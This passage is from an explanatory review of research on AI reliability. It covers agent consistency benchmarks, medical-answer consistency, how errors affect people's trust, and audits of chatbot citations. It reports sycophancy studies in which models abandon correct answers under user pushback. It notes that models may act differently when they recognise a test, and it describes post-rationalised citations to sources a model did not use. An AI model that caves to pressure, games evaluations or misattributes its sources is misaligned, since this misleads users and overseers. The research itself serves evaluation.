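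The study has other limits, most of them acknowledged in the paper. Two benchmarks cover few of the jobs people give to agents, and 26 customer service tasks are a small sample. The researchers used a language model to judge violations and only one software setup for each benchmark, and a different setup might have changed the results. Setting the temperature to zero may also have made the agents look more consistent than they are in ordinary use. The overall score leaves out safety, because an average could hide a rare but disastrous failure.

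### Results for newer models

Models released since then are still inconsistent on hard tasks. *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) gave seven models five attempts at each of 100 programming tasks in October. An attempt earned full credit only if it met every requirement.

| Model | Tasks with full credit at least once | Tasks with full credit all five times |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 47 | 9 |
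| GPT-6 Astra | 36 | 15 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 25 | 1 |

Opus 5.5 could solve more of the tasks, but GPT-6 Astra was more dependable on those it could solve. The gaps are probably wider than in everyday programming, because Vrdoljak and colleagues chose tasks that are difficult for current models. Many attempts that didn't earn full credit still completed a good part of the task. For Opus 5.5, 83% of all attempts earned at least 40% of the credit.

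Newer agents can also be much less robust than the Princeton results suggest. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) compares agents' performance on ordinary tasks and on versions with added hazards. The hazards cut the success rate of the five best models from 92.9% to 46.3%. The tool failures that Rabanser and colleagues tested reduced performance far less, so an agent's robustness evidently depends on what goes wrong.

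Most of this loss came from consistent failure, which retrying doesn't fix, rather than from inconsistency. Thirteen of the models attempted each task four times, and for all thirteen, the tasks lost on every attempt outnumbered those lost on only some.

A record of reliability applies only to the system and conditions that produced it. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, argue that any claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence from the exact version in use. A bank that updates its model or the model's instructions has to repeat the affected tests. Even current test results may mislead if the model behaves differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

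### Repeated and reworded medical questions

Language models can give broadly similar medical advice from one run to the next. *Consistency of AI-Generated Exercise Prescriptions* (2026) had a model write 20 exercise programmes for each of several patients and compared the meaning of every pair. Average similarity ranged from 0.879 to 0.939, where 1 is the maximum. It was highest for a patient recovering from colon cancer and one with knee arthritis and a risk of falling, perhaps because their conditions left fewer safe options. But the measure compares whole texts, so two programmes that differed only in recommending three or five sessions a week could score as almost identical, even though the difference would matter to the patient.

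Doctors also disagree with one another, so perfect consistency may be the wrong standard. In *Preventive Care Recommendations by Large Language Models* (2026), physicians' recommendations varied significantly more than the models' did. Short descriptions of a patient led to more variation than long ones. A patient who gives a chatbot more detail may therefore get more consistent advice, though not necessarily better advice.

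Patients also word their questions differently, and the wording can suggest an answer. In *This Treatment Works, Right?*, Yun, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) built 6,614 pairs of questions about treatments to test eight models. They varied the questions' slant (positive or negative) and style (technical or plain language). Each model received the same documents for both questions in a pair, so a difference between its answers couldn't come from different evidence. The researchers checked whether both answers pointed in the same direction. They found no significant interaction between slant and style, so there was no clear sign that technical language protects patients from the effect of a slanted question.

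A model can pass a consistency test by giving the same wrong answer every time. *Prompt Sensitivity and Answer Consistency of Small Open-Source Language Models* (2026) describes tests in which small models answered medical questions posed in five prompt styles. Gemma 2 was the most consistent and the least accurate, with accuracy between 33.0% and 43.5%. On 77 of 200 questions in one test, it chose the same wrong answer in all five styles. Today's leading chatbots are far more capable than Gemma 2, but a model of any size can be consistently wrong. A patient who rephrases a question and gets the same answer may mistake that consistency for evidence that the answer is correct.

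### Answers that change under pressure

When a user disputes a correct answer, a chatbot may abandon it in order to agree, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. Li, Miao and colleagues (2025) tested for it in *Firm or Fickle?* with eight challenges, including "Are you sure?", a claim of expertise, an insult and an appeal to what most people think. They used only questions that a model had first answered correctly, so any change of answer was a mistake.

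Their score gives more weight to early rounds, because a user may act on the first changed answer. A correct first answer earns 1 point, and each later correct answer earns a fraction of a point that shrinks each round. Suppose the fractions are 0.4, 0.16 and 0.064. A model that starts with the correct answer, keeps it after the first challenge and then answers wrongly in the next two rounds scores 1.4. If it instead answers wrongly after the first challenge and correctly in the next two rounds, it scores 1.224.

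AI models can change their answers when a user questions them, even if the user provides no new information. In *Agentic Scaffolding Amplifies Sycophantic Behavior in Large Language Models* (2026), asking "Are you sure?" led models to change 4–11% of their answers. When users asserted something false, the models abandoned 13–27.5% of the answers they had initially got right.

Changing an answer can also improve it. *FIGS* (2026) criticises SycEval, an earlier test that includes medical questions, because its overall sycophancy rate counts corrected mistakes along with abandoned correct answers. A chatbot that never admitted an error would therefore get the best possible score.

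Chatbots may also change some answers without any pressure, because their output varies. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, separated this variation from the effect of pressure by replaying each conversation with and without the user's objection, running about 760,000 replays with 11 leading models. In one set of 240 short moral cases, each model judged whether an action was wrong or acceptable. The cases come with consensus verdicts, but Huang and Zhang did not treat these as the truth, so the results show how easily a model changes its judgement, not how often it makes mistakes.

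The results depended heavily on how the user objected. When the user stated the opposite opinion fairly confidently, GPT-5 mini changed its answer 38.1 percentage points more often than without the objection. When the user only expressed doubt, the increase was 4.7 points. Claude Haiku 4.5 showed the reverse pattern, with an increase of 13.1 points for the opposite opinion and 21.7 for doubt. The models that changed their answers most in response to opinions were not generally those that did so most in response to doubt. A ranking of chatbots by sycophancy would therefore depend on which objection the testers chose.

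Pressure had the most effect where a model's answers already varied. A confident opinion raised the rate at which Claude Sonnet 5 changed its answer by 25.5 points overall, but by 91.7 points on the ten cases where its repeated answers had varied most. Users probably argue most about difficult cases, so averages may understate how often a chatbot gives way in real disputes.

Huang and Zhang also tested arithmetic, where there is a correct answer. Under pressure, one model worked through the problem again and corrected itself, which gave the user a reason to accept the new answer. Another model abandoned correct answers without showing any new working.

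### Equal treatment of similar people

An AI system that behaves inconsistently can treat people unequally by chance. Rabanser and colleagues give the example of an airline's AI agent that approves the same refund request on three of five attempts. If five customers made that request in identical circumstances, two might be denied a refund for no reason. Making the agent give the same answer to the same request every time would remove this kind of inequality.

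A perfectly consistent system can still be biased. Suppose a bank's model is right about 95 of 100 applicants in one district and 75 of 100 in another, and always gives the same file the same score. Its outcome consistency is a perfect 1, yet applicants in the second district are five times as likely to get a wrong decision. Rabanser and colleagues leave fairness out of their measures, so a high reliability score is not evidence that a system is fair.

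A bank can test for unequal treatment by changing only the name or postcode in a file and checking whether the score changes. It can also compare error rates between groups, at least among the applicants it accepted. Both tests require someone to decide which differences between people should count. A postcode may help predict repayment but also reveal an applicant's likely ethnicity, so the model may treat two people differently even though they are alike in every way that the law or the public considers relevant.

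## How do errors and inconsistent answers change people's trust?

Most people never see the results of tests like these. They judge an AI system by the answers they get, and they may change their minds about it when it makes a mistake or contradicts itself. Researchers studied this reaction long before chatbots existed, in people who worked with autopilots, factory controllers and navigation aids.

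### Trust in automation

Lee and See reviewed that research in *Trust in automation* (2004). They describe three bases for trust: a machine's performance, how it works, and the purpose its designers intended. Someone new to a machine may know only its purpose. After that, trust depends largely on watching the machine work. A good record may still not be enough, since Everett, Claessens and colleagues find that trust in AI concerns morality as well as performance.

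According to Lee and See, a machine's worst behaviour has the most influence on trust, and early failures have a lasting effect even if the machine improves. Predictability can matter more than the size of a fault. In studies of factory controllers, a small fault with unpredictable effects damaged trust more than a large but constant one. People will even rely on a machine they know is faulty, because they can allow for a fault they understand, as with a scale that always reads two kilos too heavy.

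Trust also affects what people learn about a machine's reliability. People who distrust a machine stop using it and may never learn that it has improved, while people who trust it check it less and can miss its failures. When the automated navigation on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned, the crew did not intervene, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In experiments, people who monitored a highly reliable system while doing other tasks often overlooked its failures, and experienced pilots did no better. People who only had to monitor the system caught almost all of its failures.

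### Algorithm aversion

In *Algorithm Aversion* (2015), Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested whether people are less forgiving of a statistical model than of a person. They ran five studies with 2,367 participants. In the first, 361 people played a university admissions officer and predicted how well real business students had done compared with their classmates. Some participants first watched a model make 15 predictions, some made 15 of their own, some did both and some did neither. Everyone except the last group learned the student's actual result after each of these predictions.

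Everyone then chose whether to be paid for the model's predictions or their own about ten more students. Each prediction within five percentiles of the right answer earned a dollar. The model's predictions were worth more, $1.78 on average against $1.38, but people who had seen the model make predictions chose it less often than people who had not.

The same thing happened when people predicted how US states ranked by number of departing airline passengers, where their errors were almost twice as large as the model's. It also happened when people chose between the model's predictions and another participant's. In the groups that saw both the model and a person make predictions, 83% of participants saw the model do better, yet these groups were among the least likely to choose it. Seeing a person make mistakes did not significantly reduce how often participants chose that person's predictions.

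The strength of the effect varied between studies. In the first airline study, it was not statistically significant among people who had seen the model beat them. Dietvorst and colleagues had also found weaker results in some similar earlier studies, so they repeated the airline study with 1,036 people and found a clear effect. The business school task may also make participants look less reasonable than they were. The model's predictions missed by about 23 percentiles on average and people's own by about 27, so anyone who watched 15 such misses had reason to doubt both.

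People in these studies who had not seen the model at work were more confident in its predictions than in the human ones. In some later experiments, people gave advice more weight when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person, which researchers call algorithm appreciation. The findings of aversion and appreciation can both be right if people expect a lot of algorithms and are disappointed when they see one fail.

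It is less certain that people judge machines more harshly than they judge other people. Lee and See describe an experiment in which participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand over control of a pump. The same automatic controller took over in every case, but some participants knew this and others thought it was a human colleague. Trust fell quickly in both groups when performance declined.

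People's confidence in their own ability also affects whether they choose a model. When Dietvorst and colleagues paid for any prediction within 20 percentiles, a much easier target, people became more confident in themselves and chose the model less. People seemed more willing to choose the model over a stranger's predictions than over their own, although this compares separate experiments. A loan officer may therefore resist a model more than a manager who only compares the officer's record with the model's.

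*Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts, even slightly. A bank that let its officers adjust each of a model's scores by a few points might get them to use the model more, though some scores would be less accurate.

### Several answers to the same question

These participants saw the right answer after every prediction. Chatbot users rarely do, but they can ask the same question again and compare the responses.

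In *The Impact of Revealing Large Language Model Stochasticity on Trust*, Swoopes, Holloway and Glassman (2025) showed 19 people, nearly all graduate students, a single answer from GPT-4 and, separately, two sets of ten answers to the same question. The number of answers had no significant effect on questionnaire ratings of trust, which is unsurprising with so few people. In interviews, however, several participants treated agreement between the answers as a sign of accuracy. One who had asked whether Jupiter is denser than Saturn said that if the main answer never changed, "I wouldn't even check Google."

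Conflicting answers had less predictable effects. One participant concluded that the model had "no idea what it's talking about", but another thought that varied answers showed how much the model knew. People who had asked for advice on work and family life welcomed variety more.

In a larger experiment, reported in *One vs. Many*, Lee, Son and colleagues (2024) asked 252 people which European country has the most Nobel laureates in science. Participants answered, read one, two or three passages by a language model, and answered again. Some passages correctly named the United Kingdom and others named Germany. The table covers people whose first answer differed from the one that all or most of their passages gave.

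| What people read | Switched from a wrong answer to the right one | Switched from the right answer to a wrong one |
|---|---|---|
| One passage | 11 of 12 | 3 of 3 |
| Two or three passages that agreed | 25 of 26 | 15 of 16 |
| Three passages, of which two agreed | 27 of 38 (71%) | 11 of 16 (69%) |

Disagreement made people less willing to follow the model, but by about the same amount whether the majority answer was right or wrong, so they didn't become noticeably better at telling which answer to accept. Some counted how often each answer appeared. "I was confident because Germany came out twice out of the three passages," one participant wrote. The groups were small and everyone answered the same question, so the percentages are rough.

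After allowing for how many of the passages were correct, Lee and colleagues found that people who read two passages did better on comprehension questions when the passages conflicted, apparently because the conflict made them read more carefully. People who read three passages did not show this benefit. People rated the AI as less capable when its passages conflicted. Similarly, participants in *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) relied less on a language model when its responses were inconsistent.

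Whether matching answers are good evidence that a chatbot is right depends on why it makes mistakes. Suppose a chatbot answers yes-or-no questions and is wrong 10% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, the chance that three answers to the same question are all wrong is 0.1³, or 0.1%, so three matching answers are almost certainly right. But suppose the chatbot always gives the same answer to the same question and has learned the wrong answer to 10% of questions. Three matching answers will then be wrong 10% of the time, as often as a single answer.

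Real models make both kinds of mistake. The small medical models that repeated one wrong answer in all five prompt styles are one example, and GPT-4 in the experiment by Swoopes and colleagues is another. One puzzle described three women and asked which of them had an elder brother. Keira was the oldest child in her family, Clarissa was the youngest in hers, and both had brothers. The third woman had a sister. The answer is Clarissa, but eight of the ten responses on one screen began by naming Keira. A user who went with the majority would have been wrong, though reading further would have shown that several responses contradicted themselves.

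### After a hallucination

In everyday use, errors seem to change trust less than algorithm aversion would suggest. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about ChatGPT and similar systems. Of the 187 who used them, 49% said hallucinations had not changed their trust, 20% reported a minor decrease and 31% a significant loss.

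Some of the 49% may have had no errors to react to, because only 68% of these users said they had come across a hallucination. Others had been sceptical from the beginning and had little trust to lose, so the figure doesn't mean that half of users are indifferent to errors. The survey may also have caused part of the loss of trust it recorded, because it showed participants an example of a hallucination. One participant, who had used ChatGPT to summarise many texts, wrote, "Damn, now I have even less trust."

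Some people adjusted their trust to the task instead of raising or lowering it overall. One person trusted the information completely "if it's ok to be wrong", but only 70–80% when it had to be correct. This is sensible if people also check the answers that matter. Ryser and colleagues cite a global study by KPMG and the University of Melbourne in which 66% of employees relied on AI output without checking its accuracy, and over half reported making mistakes at work because they relied on AI too much.

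Many chatbots now answer on behalf of an airline, a hospital or an employer, and users may take the answer as the organisation's own. Blanchard, Garvey and O'Laughlin (2026), in *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors*, reviewed the evidence on how people handle errors in such advice. They separate scepticism, verification and reliance because one does not guarantee the next. For example, a passenger can doubt a chatbot's account of the refund rules and follow it anyway, or check it and still miss the mistake. Nearly all the studies they reviewed measured reliance, but few measured scepticism directly, and studies of organisations' own chatbots in real use are rare, so it is unclear whether a familiar company name makes people less careful.

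General warnings don't seem to make people much more careful. In one experiment that Blanchard and colleagues describe, telling medical students that "ChatGPT can make mistakes" did not change how they used its diagnostic advice. Descriptions of where a system tends to fail worked better, helping people catch errors and rely on the system more appropriately in three kinds of task. This fits the older finding that people can work with a system when they know its faults.

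A warning doesn't necessarily protect an organisation. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, the airline argued that its chatbot was a separate entity. The tribunal rejected this and held the airline responsible for the chatbot's misleading information, even though the correct information was elsewhere on its website.

### What one person can't see

Personal experience is weak evidence about rare failures. If a chatbot makes a serious mistake in one answer out of 100, someone who asks it 20 questions has an 82% chance (0.99²⁰) of seeing none. Even 100 good answers in a row don't rule out an error rate of 3%, because a chatbot with that rate would still answer 100 questions without a serious mistake about one time in 20.

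A single early mistake is just as hard to interpret. If a loan officer watches a model make 15 predictions, the chance of seeing exactly one wrong prediction is about 13% whether the model is wrong 1% or 20% of the time. An officer who has seen only that mistake is therefore guessing, whether they give up on the model or keep using it.

These calculations assume that people recognise every mistake, which they don't. In the survey by Ryser and colleagues, 14% of users were unsure whether they had ever met a hallucination. Of those who had noticed one, 58% said they recognised it by the poor quality of the content, so they could easily have missed a well-written falsehood. If a user notices only a quarter of a chatbot's errors, an error rate of 4% will look like 1%. The user may also learn to watch for clumsy mistakes and trust well-written ones.

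Testers can collect evidence that is out of reach for a single user. If a system fails once in 1,000 cases, a tester who runs 10,000 cases with known answers should see about ten failures. Published test results are far more informative than a few weeks of personal use, as long as the test questions resemble the user's own and the tests cover the version the user has.

Certification is easier for users because they only have to know who checked the system. Lee and See point out that people trust engineers they have never met because of the education and regulation behind the profession. People in the choice experiments relied on others' checks in the same way when they favoured medical AI that a regulator or well-known hospital had approved.

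Incident reports can reveal failures too rare for users or testers to find. A failure that occurs once in 100,000 uses will happen about ten times in a million, and each affected user might dismiss it as a fluke until someone puts the reports together. But readers can't calculate an error rate from the reports unless the operator also publishes how often people used the system. The reports also include only failures that somebody noticed, so a convincing false answer may never be reported.

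## How do AI systems attach sources to answers, and do the sources support them?

People can't learn how often a chatbot is wrong from a few weeks of use, but they can check an individual answer if it cites a source. The source only helps if the linked page supports the answer. In audits from 2026, the share of cited statements that their sources didn't support ranged from about one in ten to more than half, depending on the system and how the auditors counted.

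### Three ways to link an answer to a source

In retrieval-augmented generation, the system retrieves documents before it writes an answer. In the most common set-up, according to *Improving Reliability and Explainability of Medical Question Answering Through Atomic Fact-Checking*, software splits the documents into short passages and turns each one into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. It does the same with the user's question and picks the passages whose numbers are most similar. The language model then receives the question and the passages together and writes an answer, with markers that point to the passages. The operator can record which passages the model received. But the model also draws on what it learned in training, so it may not have used a passage it received.

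Other systems write the answer first, from what the model learned in training, and then search for pages that agree with it to attach as citations. These citations can't show where the answer came from, because the model didn't have the pages when it wrote. They can still help a reader who only wants to know whether a statement is true, and the search can catch mistakes if the software corrects or removes statements that it finds no support for. However, a search for pages that agree with a claim will often find one even if the claim is false. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) also describes a mixed version. The model reads documents before it writes, but the citations come from a separate search afterwards, and readers see the same numbered links as with the other methods.

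A third approach is to search the model's training data for an answer's origins. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that finds the longest stretches of a model's output that appear word for word in its trillions of tokens of training text, then ranks the documents that contain them. A match proves that the wording was in the training data, but not that the model got its answer from that document, since thousands of others may contain the same phrase.

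Small changes in wording can make it harder to match text to its source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) describes a test of OLMoTrace on computer code in which researchers had renamed parts, such as variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, which rarely contained a new name. On snippets of more than 15 tokens, the new names broke the text into short pieces that many documents shared, and the true source no longer ranked first.

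Influence estimates predict how a model's output would have changed if a particular document had been missing from the training data. Retraining the model without the document would test this directly, but repeating that for millions of documents would take far too much computing. Researchers instead estimate the effect from how training on the document would have shifted the model's weights. This comes closer to showing cause than text matching does. But if hundreds of documents contain the same fact, removing any one of them changes almost nothing, so each can have a tiny influence even though the model learned the fact from them. Both text matching and influence estimates require the training data, which the makers of the leading commercial models don't publish.

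### Citation precision and recall

Citation precision is the share of citations that support the statement they are attached to. Citation recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support.

Suppose a chatbot answers a question about mortgages in five statements. The first three have one citation each, and the cited pages support them. The fourth cites a page that doesn't support it, and the fifth has no citation. Three of the five statements have full support, so recall is 60%. Three of the four citations support their statements, so precision is 75%. If the chatbot dropped the unsupportive citation, precision would rise to 100% and recall would stay at 60%. If it kept that citation and added two irrelevant ones to the first statement, recall would still be 60%, but precision would fall to 50%.

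Auditors have to decide which sentences need a citation. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026) uses a language model to make that decision. Numbers and comparisons need a citation, introductory phrases don't, and a claim without a required citation gets a recall score of zero. The same model counts a citation as relevant if it supports some of a statement's key points, so a citation can count towards precision even when the statement fails on recall.

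Neither measure shows whether the statements are true. A chatbot that copied five false statements from five web pages and cited each page correctly would score 100% on both.

### Whether the model used the source

A citation can support a statement even if the model never relied on the cited source. Wallat and colleagues give the example of a model that answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The output would be the same whether the model took the answer from the document or produced the answer from its training and then matched it to a document that agreed, which the researchers call post-rationalisation. They call a citation faithful only if the model had retrieved the document, and the document supports the statement and had a causal effect on it.

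As with explanations, not everyone needs citations to be faithful, but a hospital that has just replaced a guideline does. If its chatbot's advice comes from training rather than the source it cites, the chatbot may keep giving the old advice and cite the new guideline wherever the wording looks similar.

To test for post-rationalisation, Wallat and colleagues used Command R+, which the company Cohere trained to answer from documents. They gave it real users' questions with five Wikipedia passages each. From each answer they took a short phrase that had a citation, such as "Emperor penguin", added it to the end of a different passage, and asked the question again. The added phrase alone doesn't support the answer, so a model that cited what it had relied on should have ignored it.

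When the model repeated its earlier statement, it cited the altered passage in 12% of cases if the passage was random, 57% if the model had identified it as relevant but hadn't cited it, and 55% if the model had cited it for something else. The test shows that matching words can be enough to produce a citation. It doesn't quite support the researchers' conclusion that up to 57% of citations are post-rationalised, because it measures how often a planted phrase attracts a citation, not how many ordinary citations are unfaithful. It also covers only one model, from 2024.

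### Medical and news answers

Audits of AI search engines go back to at least 2023, when Liu, Zhang and Liang evaluated how well readers could verify the answers. For medicine, the best-known audit is SourceCheckup, an automated system that creates medical questions and scores how well the sources support each answer. *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) reports its results for seven models on 800 questions, a test that produced 58,000 pairs of statements and sources. Depending on the model, 50–90% of the answers contained something the sources didn't support. GPT-4o with web search did better than most, but about 30% of its statements were still unsupported.

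An earlier version, *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* (2024), found that the automated scores agreed with the consensus of three doctors 88% of the time, and that models without web access gave valid links only 40–70% of the time. According to Stanford HAI's summary of the work, retrieval fixed the invalid links, but models still cited real pages that didn't support their answers. All these models are now old.

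In the largest audit of news answers, *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), journalists from 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries assessed how ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity answered questions about current affairs. The European Broadcasting Union ran the study with the BBC. According to MediaPost's *AI Assistants Provide Answers Full Of Errors, Study Says*, 45% of the answers had at least one significant problem, and 31% had serious sourcing problems, such as missing, misleading or incorrect attributions. Gemini had significant problems in 76% of its answers, mostly because of poor sourcing.

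The EBU (2025) said it was looking for ways to continue the research on a rolling basis. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still reported the figures from October 2025. Those figures describe products that are more than a year old, and companies have since replaced the models behind them.

### The right answer from the wrong passage

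A link to a 40-page document isn't much help unless the reader knows where to look. *CiteVQA* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests 20 models on answering questions about PDFs and marking the part of the page that contains the evidence. It has 1,897 questions on 711 documents from seven fields, and a model gets credit only if both the answer and the marked passage are correct.

| Model | Answer quality (out of 100) | Answer and passage both correct |
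|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 86.1 | 76.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 87.1 | 59.0% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 85.9 | 17.5% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B (best open model) | 72.3 | 22.5% |

The first three models gave answers of almost equal quality but differed greatly in how well they could point to the evidence. A bank or law firm that compared only the answers would miss this difference. The first column is a grade and the second is a success rate, so subtracting one from the other does not give the percentage of wrong citations.

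Ma and colleagues warn that a model may guess from background knowledge and then cite the wrong passage. That probably doesn't explain every case, because they had removed questions that another model could answer without the documents. In many cases the model may have read the right passage but failed to mark it. Drawing a box around a table is a separate skill from reading it, and *Evidence Attribution in Visual Document Understanding without Coordinates or Region Labels* (2026) explores ways for models to cite evidence without drawing boxes. Whether the model guessed or failed to mark the passage it used, the reader is shown a passage that doesn't contain the answer.

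### Three audits of Google's AI Overviews

Google's AI Overviews are summaries with links that appear above the ordinary search results. They reach more than two billion people. In 2026, three teams published audits of the summaries, with very different results.

| | Xu and colleagues | Oumi | Agnoli and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Period | March–April 2026 | Early 2026 | September 2026 |
| Questions | 55,393 trending searches | About 4,000 factual questions | 3,611 health questions |
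| What counted as support | Full text of any page the overview cited | The passages that the links pointed to | The pages cited for that statement |
| Share of claims supported | 89.0% | 67% | 56.7% |

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) collected 7,583 overviews and used a language model to split them into 98,020 single facts and check these against the cited pages. The pages didn't mention 7.0% of the facts, contradicted 2.7% and disagreed with one another about 1.4%. One overview described the Artemis II spacecraft as orbiting the Moon, but a page it cited explained that the craft would only loop around it. Two people checked 100 of the model's verdicts and agreed with 98.

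Even 11% may be too high, because the researchers couldn't read cited social media posts and videos, and weather pages had often changed by the time they looked. If the social media sources supported every doubtful claim in the overviews that cited them, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%.

Oumi, a company that builds tools for checking AI output, ran its test at the request of *The New York Times*. About 91% of the overviews answered the question correctly, but only 39% were correct and had support for everything else they claimed. Accuracy rose when Google moved from Gemini 2 to Gemini 3, but The Decoder reports that the share of correct answers without full support also rose, from 37% to 56%. Google objected that people don't normally search for such questions and that some of the reference answers were wrong. This is a fair objection to the accuracy figure, but errors in the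 reference answers wouldn't affect whether a page supports a claim.

The health audit, *Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), had the worst result. One overview told a parent to keep a child awake after a bump on the head, but none of the pages it cited gave that instruction. The team's software, an earlier program related to Oumi's, classified 47.1% of cited statements as supported. People who checked a sample accepted more statements than the software did, so the researchers corrected the figure to 56.7%, with an uncertainty range of 45% to 69%. Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims with no citation. If those count as unsupported, as they do in citation recall, about 40% of the factual statements that the team could assess had support.

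Agnoli and colleagues suggest that their questions were harder than those of Xu and colleagues and that the two teams used different judging software. The subject alone doesn't explain the gap, because Xu and colleagues found support for 94.8% of claims about health, more than for any other topic. That figure comes from only 74 overviews.

How each study defined support probably matters a lot too. An overview typically cites eight pages. Xu and colleagues counted a fact as supported if any of the eight contained it. Agnoli and colleagues checked only the pages attached to the statement, and Oumi checked only particular passages. A reader who opens every link may therefore find support for most of an overview, while one who opens only the nearest link will find it less often.

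In the health audit, how well sources supported an overview's statements was also unrelated to its accuracy. Agnoli and colleagues had a language model grade each overview against criteria that doctors had written for that question. Overviews with well-supported statements scored no better than others. Overviews without citations scored about the same as those with them (40.4% against 39.2% of the available points), so patients couldn't judge the advice by whether it had citations. Gemini may have answered mainly from its training or found citations after writing, or the cited pages may not have reflected current medical advice. The researchers couldn't tell which.

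About 18% of the overviews on high-risk questions, where sources are most needed, had no sources, compared with 6% on low-risk questions. However, many of the questions were much longer than an ordinary search, and the pattern was weaker among short ones.

### Research agents

Research agents search the web many times and write long reports with citations. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models as research agents on 130 questions. It checked whether each link worked, whether the page was on topic and whether the page supported the specific claim it was cited for.

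For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked and more than 80% led to a relevant page. But the pages supported the claims only 39% of the time for GPT-5 Mini and 77% for Claude Opus 4.5, the best of the group. A reader who checks only that a link opens and its headline is on the right subject would miss most of these failures.

The researchers found that citations got worse when agents could use their tools, such as search, more times. As the limit rose from 10 to 150 uses, the share of claims supported by the cited sources fell from 46% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 74% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. The links still worked and the cited pages were still relevant.

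These percentages may be too low. When a citation comes at the end of a passage, the researchers' software applies it to all the uncited sentences before it, though it may belong only to the last one. The language model that judged the claims also marked uncertain cases as unsupported. Neither problem obviously explains why support fell as the agents searched more.

Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, offer a likely reason. Many research systems divide the work among several agents. One reads pages, another writes notes from what the first found, and a third, the orchestrator, assembles the report. Facts and citations can get lost at each step. The researchers compared what each agent in three open-source systems wrote with what it had received.

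Agents that summarised one document at a time made mistakes in 1% to 15% of the sentences sampled, while an agent in Nvidia's AI-Q that summarised several documents together made mistakes in 62%. In AI-Q's finished reports, 84.7% of the errors came from the orchestrator. About 31% of the orchestrator's errors were hallucinations, and the rest were citation mistakes. In these cases, it had material that supported the sentence but left out a citation, gave an incomplete set or relied on a note that had no citation.

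An unsupported statement in a research report may therefore rest on real evidence that the reader can't get to. Part of the problem is easy to fix. When Hirsch and colleagues told the orchestrator not to use uncited material and gave it original extracts instead of another agent's notes, citation recall rose by five percentage points. *From Fluent to Verifiable* (2026) argues for going further and designing agents that link every key claim to specific evidence and leave any contradictions between sources visible.

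### What a supporting source can't settle

*When fluency outpaces provenance* separates the questions of whether a source exists, whether it supports the claim and whether it is adequate for the decision at hand. It points out that a list of links often answers only the first question. The audits above deal mainly with whether sources support the claims. Adequacy depends on things such as a medical study's age and design, and whether its patients resemble the person asking. A chatbot can accurately cite a real, relevant page and still be wrong because the page is wrong.

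The choice of sources also matters. Agnoli and colleagues found that AI Overviews cited only 44.4% of the pages in Google's own top five results, and relied more on commercial health sites such as WebMD and less on government bodies and academic hospitals. In apparent contradiction, Xu and colleagues found that overviews cited more credible websites than the first page of results did, but half of the links on those first pages led to social media and similar sites. When they compared the overviews with only the top three results, the ordinary results were slightly more credible. The two audits also measured quality differently, one by scoring individual pages and the other by rating whole websites.

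Citations also don't show what an answer leaves out. The health overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and only 21.6% for completeness, and they lost most of the accuracy points for missing content rather than false statements. The grading was somewhat harsh, because the criteria came from a test of chatbots that write longer answers. Still, an overview of headaches could describe the usual causes, support every sentence with a good source and score 100% for both citation precision and recall, but omit the symptoms that call for an ambulance.

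Some outputs, such as predictions, have no source that can confirm them. A bank's model can cite the credit file to show that an applicant missed two payments, and the bank's records to show how many past borrowers with two missed payments defaulted. But no document shows whether this applicant will default, because that hasn't happened yet. The loan officer can check the facts behind the prediction, but has to judge the prediction itself by how often similar ones came true.

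Value judgements have the same problem. Suppose the bank refuses anyone whose estimated risk of default is above 10%. The model can cite the policy that sets this limit, which proves that the bank adopted it. Whether 10% is a fair place to draw the line, or whether missed payments during an illness should count at all, is something people have to argue about.

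## How do sources change people's trust, and how do they compare with explanations?

Experiments have found that a link can make people trust an answer more even if they never open it, and that people who do open it may learn from the page that the answer is wrong. Sources help people tell right answers from wrong ones when the links lead to sound pages and people read them. Otherwise, they make an answer look better without making it easier to judge.

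### Explanations and sources in the same experiment

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, compared explanations and sources directly. They asked 308 US adults eight factual questions with two possible answers each, such as whether more than two-thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with an answer from "Theta", which the researchers described as a prototype similar to ChatGPT, but they had prepared all the answers in advance. Half of the answers were wrong, and participants didn't know which ones or how many.

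Participants saw answers alone, with an explanation, with three clickable sources, or with both. Each participant saw every format twice, once with a correct answer and once with a wrong one. The explanation was a paragraph of facts from ChatGPT that supported the answer but didn't describe how a model had reached it. The sources came from Perplexity, a search engine built on language models. They were all real and relevant, and mostly accurate.

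| What came with the answer | Agreed with correct answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Difference (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −11.0 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −4.6 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | +5.2 |
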